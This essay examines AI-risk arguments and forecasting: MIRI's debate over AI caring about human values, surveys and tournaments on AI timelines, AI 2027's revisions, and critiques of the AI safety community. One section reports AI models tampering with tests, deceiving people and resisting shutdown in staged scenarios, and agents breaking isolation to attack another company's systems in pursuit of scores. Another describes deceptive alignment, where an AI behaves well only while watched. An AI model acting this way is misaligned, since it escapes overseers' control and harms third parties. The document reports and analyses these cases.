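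The more interesting exchange was about why it should be harder to make an AI care about human values than understand them. A defender of MIRI's view argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. Training will correct an AI that misunderstands chemistry because it will make bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal need not make any. A critic answered that training can also punish bad behaviour, since developers choose what to reward. The defender replied that a sufficiently capable AI could have an unrelated goal, realise that pleasing its trainers served that goal for the moment, and earn the same rewards as an AI that shared their values. The critic thought this did not describe any training method in use. Their underlying disagreement was about how training shapes a mind, which quotations from 2008 cannot settle.

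In its technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals might still not pursue them. MIRI also called writing out the operators' full intentions "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, and suggested that an AI could learn them from data instead. That kind of learning later did much to reduce the difficulty of specifying intentions. Barnett was right that this progress is evidence about MIRI's old claims, but MIRI was also right that it is little evidence about whether an AI would care what its operators intend.

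A hypothetical example shows why both sides could be so sure. Suppose a good outcome requires solving both problems, and someone gave specification a 50% chance of being solved and caring a 10% chance. The chance of solving both was then 5%. If language models raise the chance for specification to 90%, the chance of solving both rises to 9%. That is a large change, nearly double, but a bad outcome is still about ten times as likely as a good one. Only someone who had always thought specification almost certain to be solved would have nothing to revise.

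Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspected that expecting language ability to come so late explains much of the old pessimism, because if AI learned language only just before becoming superintelligent, nobody would have time to use that ability for alignment. In fact people have had several years. But the ability arrived through neural networks that people can barely interpret, and someone on MIRI's side replied that this was a huge reason for pessimism, which early language ability offset only slightly.

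A year later, Barnett still held the same view but agreed with a reader that the post was "not well executed", because his wording had invited misunderstanding. The discussion might have gone better if more people had said what would change their minds, as Vojta Kovarik, who broadly sided with MIRI, did. He accepted that language models already care about human preferences in some sense, but asked whether that would hold up under pressure. He proposed a test that anyone can check. He would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules, without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

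### What recent misbehaviour shows

AI misbehavior, once only imagined, has now been observed. In 2025 developers and outside testers reported models that tampered with the tests their code was supposed to pass and, in staged scenarios, deceived people or resisted shutdown. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, described a more serious case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, large numbers of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company's systems. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score them.

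People who accepted the early warnings can fairly say that they predicted this. They had argued for years that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to seek information and access, get around restrictions and hide what it was doing. Many AI researchers used to treat that as science fiction. The agents did several of these things without being asked to, in pursuit of something as trivial as a score.

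But the mechanism was different from the one in the parables, where a machine literally follows a goal that a programmer wrote down. The models understood well enough what people wanted but did something else in these cases, probably because training had rewarded high scores more reliably than honest work. There were also many agents instead of one, they were far from all-powerful, and people could investigate afterwards. A researcher in 2005 who had prepared only for a single seed AI with a badly written goal would have had little advice to offer about these cases.

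The models understood their instructions but disobeyed them, which fits MIRI's side of the argument with Barnett because the failure was in caring rather than understanding. It fits at least as well with the views of Christiano and the others who expected gradual progress through machine learning. *Concrete Problems* had described reward hacking in 2016 as a fault of ordinary systems that would become more serious as they grew more capable. The misbehaviour is therefore evidence against the view that AI would simply do as it was told, but it gives little reason to choose between MIRI's theory and Christiano's.

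They differ about what happens as models become more capable. If misbehaviour is mostly an engineering fault, developers should be able to reduce it from one generation of models to the next, and the improvement should last. On MIRI's view, the improvement may be real for weak systems and then fail, because a capable AI with the wrong goals would behave well for as long as it thought people were watching. Developers would then learn less and less from good behaviour in tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in almost every alignment test, one recent model considered whether it was being tested. That already makes a low rate of misbehaviour harder to interpret, although it does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

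## Whether AI forecasters change their minds: surveys, tournaments and revised dates

The dispute over how training shapes an AI's goals may stay open for years, but people on both sides have also made forecasts that events can test sooner, including AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Since 2016 thousands of people have given timelines in surveys and tournaments, some more than once, and a few forecasters have published every change to their own. If these people were reasoning well, their forecasts should have changed when new evidence appeared.

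An outsider should also be unable to guess whether a good forecaster's next revision will go up or down, because someone who expects next year's news to raise their estimate ought to raise it now. This rule applies to the probability that something arrives by a fixed date, such as 2040. A forecaster who has to raise that probability at almost every revision has probably been too slow each time. The rule doesn't apply to a median arrival date, which can reasonably move later as years pass without the event.

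### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the largest series of surveys. In 2016, she and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results. The survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. AI Impacts repeated nearly all the questions in 2022 and 2023. The table shows the dates by which the pooled answers give a 50% chance.

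| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, a program beat the world's best Go players and language models began to write passable prose. Over the same period, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, and their date for full automation moved later. In the fourteen months before October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively. Perhaps the researchers had already expected the progress of the first six years, or perhaps they were slow to take it in and revised their forecasts only when AI became widely discussed.

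A smaller survey by another team gives some support to the second possibility. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 2019 responses from people who had also answered in 2016. Their pooled date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, although so few of them replied that this could easily be chance. Researchers in 2019 also expected many nearer milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, so they seem to have become more optimistic about those milestones but not about high-level machine intelligence.

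The 2023 dates for the two questions in the table were 69 years apart, but they should have been much closer. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, and respondents were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption. The gap is far larger than any shift between waves, so neither date is a reliable guide to when human-level AI will arrive. The shift is more informative than the dates because the questions were worded the same way in each wave.

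Even the shift needs careful interpretation, because each wave mostly reached different people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also widened the sample from two conferences to six publication venues. About 85% of those invited did not answer, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The pooled date of 2047, which quite possibly no respondent gave, also depends on the analyst. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

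The next wave, in December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A median date is the point by which a forecaster thinks the odds are even, so an early result does not by itself show bad judgment. But a result within two years is still a large surprise when the median date was thirty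 years away.

### A tournament in which few people moved

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, tested whether people would change their minds if they had good reason to listen to one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions about world events, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity.

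Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the third stage the organisers formed teams that combined the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's forecasts and reasons before making final changes. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

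At the end of the tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the typical expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, superforecasters gave 0.38% and AI experts 3%. The two groups had barely converged after months of argument, and the organisers considered the lack of movement on both sides one of the main puzzles in their results.

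The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's estimates cannot go on disagreeing. These participants started from different beliefs. Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened, and humanity has never gone extinct, while many of the experts began with an argument about what a superintelligence would do. The stalemate shows that each group gave the other's judgment very little weight, but given these different starting points, it doesn't prove that anybody was irrational. Nothing happened during those five months that bore directly on extinction, so the participants had new arguments to respond to but hardly any new evidence.

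Evidence came later from the tournament's shorter-term questions. These were resolvable forecasts, meaning predictions with a date and a test clear enough that opponents would agree on whether they came true. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

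The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds three benchmarks, which are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. Superforecasters had put the chance that models would score as high as they did at about 7% to 20%, depending on the benchmark, while experts had put it at about 21% to 44%.

Both groups thought the Olympiad medal unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If that question were the only evidence, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better should now, by Bayes' rule, give a 79% chance that the experts do. The benchmark results also favor the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would produce all four errors.

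The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and the long-term risk they saw, so these results don't settle the argument about extinction.

### Asking the same people again

A tournament cannot show how people respond to news that arrives after it ends. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's continuing project, which asks computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. In 2026 the project also repeated a question it had asked its panellists in the summer of 2025, so each person's new answer can be compared with their old one (LEAP, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*).

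In the panel's early answers, from 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less, though they all had the same public information. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the following year. This counts in favour of the more optimistic group, but a person who said 30% may have been sensible but unlucky.

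Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, reviewed the panel's forecasts in an October 2026 article. The superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and the experts somewhat less. Most panellists had expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had an interest in finding that sceptics were wrong, but he also reported his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave to AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He added that most forecasters, including him, had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by then.

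The superforecasters underestimated AI progress in both 2022 and 2025. Good revision should prevent such a repeated error, since anyone who noticed the first set of errors could have improved the second set of forecasts by expecting faster progress on every AI question. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he assumed that the faster pace of AI improvement since 2024 would fall partway back to the older trend, but it stayed high.

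Researchers can also misreport what a survey measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the scenario. But someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower might think rapid progress had almost no chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording after a blogger called titotal pointed this out, as commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledged.

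People who expect human-level AI soon also tend to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, but the two expectations don't have to go together. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagrees with people who have short timelines mainly because he thinks benchmarks are less informative about general ability. For someone with that view, good benchmark scores are not a reason to change the forecast date, and a short-term test has to measure something else, such as how much work AI can take over from people.

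### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has the most complete public record of revising its forecasts. Kokotajlo had written a story in 2021 about the following five years, and *Introducing AI 2027* says that by 2025 the story read like a garbled but basically reasonable history. In April 2025 the group published a sequel, "AI 2027", in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent.

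2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, though readers naturally took it as the predicted date. His median had already moved to 2028, but the group kept the scenario in 2027, partly because rewriting it would have been annoying. The mode can be much earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and spreads the rest over several decades, with less on every other year, 2027 is the mode even though the median may be in the 2030s.

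In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland list their past median forecasts for when an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually everything. They reconstructed some of the older figures from remarks about slightly different events.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
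| 2018 | about 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

In the nine months after "AI 2027" appeared, Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years, much more than the passage of time would explain. He explained publicly that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the new dates with 2027, and the group complained that this and similar articles had compared an old mode with a new median. Promoters who cared only about attention would have little reason to publish a later date, so the episode is good evidence that the group was trying to base its forecasts on the facts.

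Some of the changes came from fixing the model. It relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters had to decide whether each doubling of this horizon would take as long as the last or less time. If every doubling takes six months, going from one hour to about 1,000 hours takes ten doublings, or 60 months. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 39 months. Reaching a million hours takes 120 months in the first case and 53 in the second, where the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. Yudkowsky's 36-month sum from 1996 has the same form as the second case.

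The model's answer therefore depended heavily on an assumption that nobody could yet check against data. Titotal criticised this part of the model in June 2025. After correcting it the next month, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033. The group itself called the weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Nobody knew what horizon would be long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. The group also began using other evidence, including how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn.

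By then the forecast dates were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace those programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made little difference, but in November the group changed its forecast more sharply than at any time since "AI 2027".

### The November revision

METR had studied Anthropic and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because its researchers were using AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

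All the forecasters in the group now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In January, Lifland's median date for that was 2035.

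To reach these figures, they used several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, AI researchers of this kind typically arrived in February 2027.

Discarding the simulated futures that don't fit new evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, but it works only if the model is sound. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model itself becomes suspect. Suppose the forecasters had been 80% confident that both the model and METR's estimate were right, and that a reading this high had a 30% chance if either was wrong. Their confidence in the two should then fall to about 35%, and the few simulated futures that survived would deserve only part of the weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why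 the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. The simple extrapolations do not depend on the model, but they do depend on METR's figure or on what companies report about themselves. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were "updating too quickly" (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Tadepalli's main objection is that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate this research, but expect progress to stall afterwards because other kinds of expertise need data that a laboratory cannot easily collect. METR did not study whether progress would stall at that point, so its findings give these people no reason to abandon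 their view. Tadepalli also thinks that having more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI contributes less of the acceleration, and AI progress is less likely to speed itself up.

The objection is strong against the group's forecast for AI that surpasses experts at everything, but much weaker against its forecast for AI researchers, because METR's evidence is relevant to that forecast.

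### Marking the scenario

The scenario can also be checked against events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, estimated that reality was about a month behind. That was a sizeable lag because the scenario was barely half a year old. Five months of predicted progress had taken about six, so progress had run at about 83% of the predicted pace.

The forecasters graded themselves more harshly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75% as more data came in. They had also got 75% for the original period when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, but they reported the lower figure because they thought it was the better guide.

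An average also hides how much the predictions varied in accuracy. In early 2026, the group estimated that AI was boosting AI research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that point. This boost drives the whole scenario. In November, METR estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a swing within a year could equally mean that automation had suddenly sped up or that nobody measures the boost well. Revenue is much easier to check, and the scenario underestimated it. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

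### A sceptic's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, is the best case for checking whether sceptics revise their forecasts any better. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has marked them every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh annual update. None of the futurists whose forecasts volunteers later scored had kept such a regular public account.

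Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime. Such a prediction fails only if the thing arrives early. When he wrote that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, he was going to be right every year that nothing much happened. Believers who give no date have the opposite advantage, because a delay can't prove them wrong. A sceptic's string of correct predictions like these is weak evidence unless other people at the time expected those things sooner. Many did expect self-driving cars sooner, and Brooks deserves a lot of credit for that prediction.

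Some of Brooks's predictions were riskier. He expected that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond the deep learning of 2018, and he counted chatbots as its arrival in 2023. The timing was good, although he had not foreseen what it would be. He also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would carry people between any two points they chose in a major American city, even within a limited area. Waymo's cars have been doing this for several years. Brooks has emphasised that the company's staff help the cars remotely when they get stuck, so whether he was wrong depends on how much help a driverless car may have, which he is badly placed to decide because the prediction was his.

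Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, includes a section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what surprised him. These admissions are useful, but a scorecard records whether fixed predictions came true, not whether their author changed his mind. Brooks also gives no probabilities that a reader could follow from year to year.

In mid-2026 Brooks retired the tables of his 2018 predictions. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* explains that few dates were left to come due and that many technologies had developed in unexpected directions. He will keep writing yearly reviews, now built around the broader predictions in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which run to the start of 2036. One is that successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general calculations. His reasons for the change are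 sensible, but predictions about a direction are harder to score than predictions about a year, and some of his longest-range claims about AI will now come due after the regular table updates have ended.

Other sceptics' predictions have held up less well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw what happened in 2026.

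### Do they follow the evidence or one another?

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have also revised their dates. In *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026), the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within a year.

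Most of the forecasters Mowshowitz describes were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had revised their forecasts independently, and they would share any mistake METR made. Mowshowitz thought the direction was right but that some people were overreacting. He also complained that much of the evidence had been public for months, and that many of these forecasters were making up for not updating earlier. If he is right, they were waiting for a source they trusted, or perhaps for others to go first.

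The forecasters' own notes contain some direct evidence that other people influence their forecasts. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024, and recalls that this was at least partly because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Kokotajlo announced a later date in August 2025, the day after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had just published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which also moved to a later date. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved to earlier dates that year. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster described his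 numbers by how close they were to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then admitted that his views were not very stable.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart in 2021, 11 in January 2024 and 3 in April 2025. In the persuasion tournament, people with opposing views argued for months and hardly changed their minds. The obvious difference is that Kokotajlo and Lifland were colleagues who respected each other and were building a model together. Such people exchange good arguments, but they also find it uncomfortable to keep disagreeing widely. Kokotajlo moved too, because Lifland's work with Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him to lengthen his timeline in February 2025. The group was therefore not just drifting towards its most excited member.

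Forecasters can also go wrong by discounting their community's views. In 2021 Lifland put his median at 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety already tend to expect AI soon. This was a reasonable caution against following the group, but the next year he found that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he began to move towards the views he had been discounting.

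## Studies of the AI safety community and the safeguards proposed for it

Kokotajlo and Lifland began with very different views and came to hold similar ones after working together. Such convergence is more worrying in a closed group, where few outsiders check the shared premises. Researchers have tried to find out how closed the AI safety community is by describing how it works and analyzing who writes papers with whom.

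### How closed the community is

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with its own shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members came together around the ideas of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good), existential risk (the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects) and AI safety itself. The community spreads these ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student could read an argument on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, see a forecast that makes it look urgent, and win a prize for a paper developing it, without meeting anyone who rejects the premise.

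*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) summarises the study's concerns that a fairly small, close-knit group has a large influence on policy, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and risks becoming a monoculture. A description of this kind can show that channels such as forums, careers and prizes exist, as they also do in cancer research, but not how much of anyone's belief they explain.

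Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which mostly studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled papers and authors by their vocabulary, then mapped who had written papers together. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about 50% if people in two fields of similar size chose co-authors at random. More than 85% of the connections between the fields came from 5% of the papers. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the map raised the share of collaborations within one field to 90.7%.

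These figures probably overstate the divide. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had used both vocabularies, and the published percentages are consistent only if the calculation left these people out or assigned each of them to one camp. The study also covers only conference papers, so it misses the forums where the safety community does much of its arguing. Some separation is normal among specialists; heart surgeons, for example, seldom write papers with epidemiologists. But it still means that the people most likely to question a paper's premises rarely help write it.

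*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of human subjects less and to work across disciplines less often. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so the gap may be wider among researchers who don't attend.

### The charge that AI safety carries transhumanism forward

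Some critics think the community's main problem is its intellectual origins. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). They treat these as one family of ideas that motivates the effort to build AGI, and trace it to twentieth-century eugenics. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) summarise Gebru and Torres as arguing that this outlook owes less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose, an objection that does not depend on the field's origins.

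*Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and traces how it became one. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarianism embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to listen to them. In 2002 one of these transhumanists, James Hughes, advised the others to stress safety and fairness. Transhumanists then presented their goals as a way of saving lives, which Gleiberman calls "transhumanitarianism". In 2003 Bostrom calculated that colonising space one second sooner could allow more than 10^29 additional people to live, but concluded that preventing extinction mattered even more than speed. Effective altruists later adopted this reasoning. According to Gleiberman, their work on global poverty helped bring people to it, because someone who accepts a duty to people far away can be led to accept one to people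 far in the future.

Gleiberman thinks warnings about AI protect the project through "inoculation", in which promoters admit a technology's dangers before critics can raise them. The warnings also make the technology seem inevitable, so that the only remaining question is who should build it safely.

Gleiberman's family tree is largely accurate, and the same people appear throughout it. The claim about strategy is weaker. Hughes's advice shows what one transhumanist recommended, but the better-documented explanation for Yudkowsky's reversal that year is that he found a flaw in his plan. Inoculation is also hard to test, because both praise for AI and warnings about it count as promotion, whether open or disguised. MIRI's campaign since 2023 to stop the technology should be evidence against the theory, but Gleiberman could reply that MIRI's leaders still want the transhumanist future eventually.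 Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, set out the usual reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else advocates of prevention believe. Ćirković (2026), a transhumanist answering a hostile book in *The penalty of Adams*, similarly argues that nobody's preferred future can happen if humanity dies out. But Ćirković dismisses the idea that advanced AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense", so transhumanism and fear of AI don't have to go together. Some people who fear AI also came from outside these groups. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed a public warning of extinction in 2023, reached that position after a career in mainstream AI research.

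An idea's origin can affect how much weight to give the people who believe it, though it doesn't settle whether the idea is true. If a group would have warned that AI was dangerous whether or not it was, the warning is not evidence of danger, and outsiders have to judge the argument for themselves. Knowing the origin can also show them which assumptions to check. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of an AI-transformed society rest on assumptions inherited from writers such as Vinge and Kurzweil, for example that technological progress keeps accelerating. Critics can check that assumption against the history of technology, but they can't check an accusation about motives that way.

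### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Another common charge is that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a cause of present harms or a source of benefits, then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group, participants worried more about these problems than about catastrophe.

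This is good evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity. Emma Hoes had no obvious sympathy for the people the result helps. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes her post announcing it, in which she described their fear as "sci-fi doom". But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines. Grant committees and parliaments have limited money and time, so they may have to choose between risks even if newspaper readers do not. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. To test the charge about money, researchers would have to track grants and research jobs over several years.

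Warnings of extinction may not be very good at recruiting the public either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. The researchers work for advocacy organisations and were looking for effective messages. If their result holds, a community that chose its expectations mainly to win over the public would have chosen different ones. The AI safety community could still have chosen its expectations to attract donors or talented young researchers.

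### Turning a warning into a forecast

Their origins and popularity cannot show whether the warnings about AI are correct. The proposed safeguards address that question more directly by making it harder to hold a belief that no evidence could change. The most familiar is to replace vague warnings with forecasts that can be checked, and to score them publicly. This guards against people postponing predicted dates or changing what their claims mean after the event.

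Take the warning "AI could soon cause a disastrous cyberattack". Someone who believes it might write instead:

There is a 15% probability that an attack on computer systems will kill or injure at least 100 people before 1 January 2030, and that an official inquiry published by the end of 2030 will conclude that AI agents carried out most of the attack without human direction.

The new version has a deadline, a threshold, a rule for deciding whether AI was responsible, a judge and a probability. The threshold resembles one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, from a question about a cyber breach that kills or injures 100 people before 2030. Each choice excludes some cases. For example, the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 would not count because nobody was hurt, although many people would call it serious.

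Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the attack happens, the believer scores 0.72 and a sceptic who said 2% scores 0.96. If it doesn't, the believer scores 0.02 and the sceptic scores almost zero.

One question can provide very little evidence about whom to trust. Suppose an onlooker initially trusts the believer and the sceptic equally. If the attack happens, Bayes' rule raises the onlooker's trust in the believer from 50% to 88%, but if it does not, trust falls only to 46%. The onlooker would need about 17 independent questions like this, all without an attack, to favour the sceptic by ten to one. People who warn of unlikely events therefore need to make many forecasts before their record means much.

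The rewritten forecast also covers less than the original fear. Many people in AI safety worry about cyberattacks mainly as a step towards an AI that nobody can control, and a correct forecast about 100 casualties is little evidence about that risk. The outcome they fear most can't be scored if it happens, because nobody would be left to calculate the score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100. If it doesn't, an answer of 20% scores 0.04 and an answer of zero scores a perfect 0, so anyone who cares about their score should say zero, whatever they believe. For an ordinary event, the honest answer is better, because someone who believes 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 for saying so and 0.20 for saying zero.

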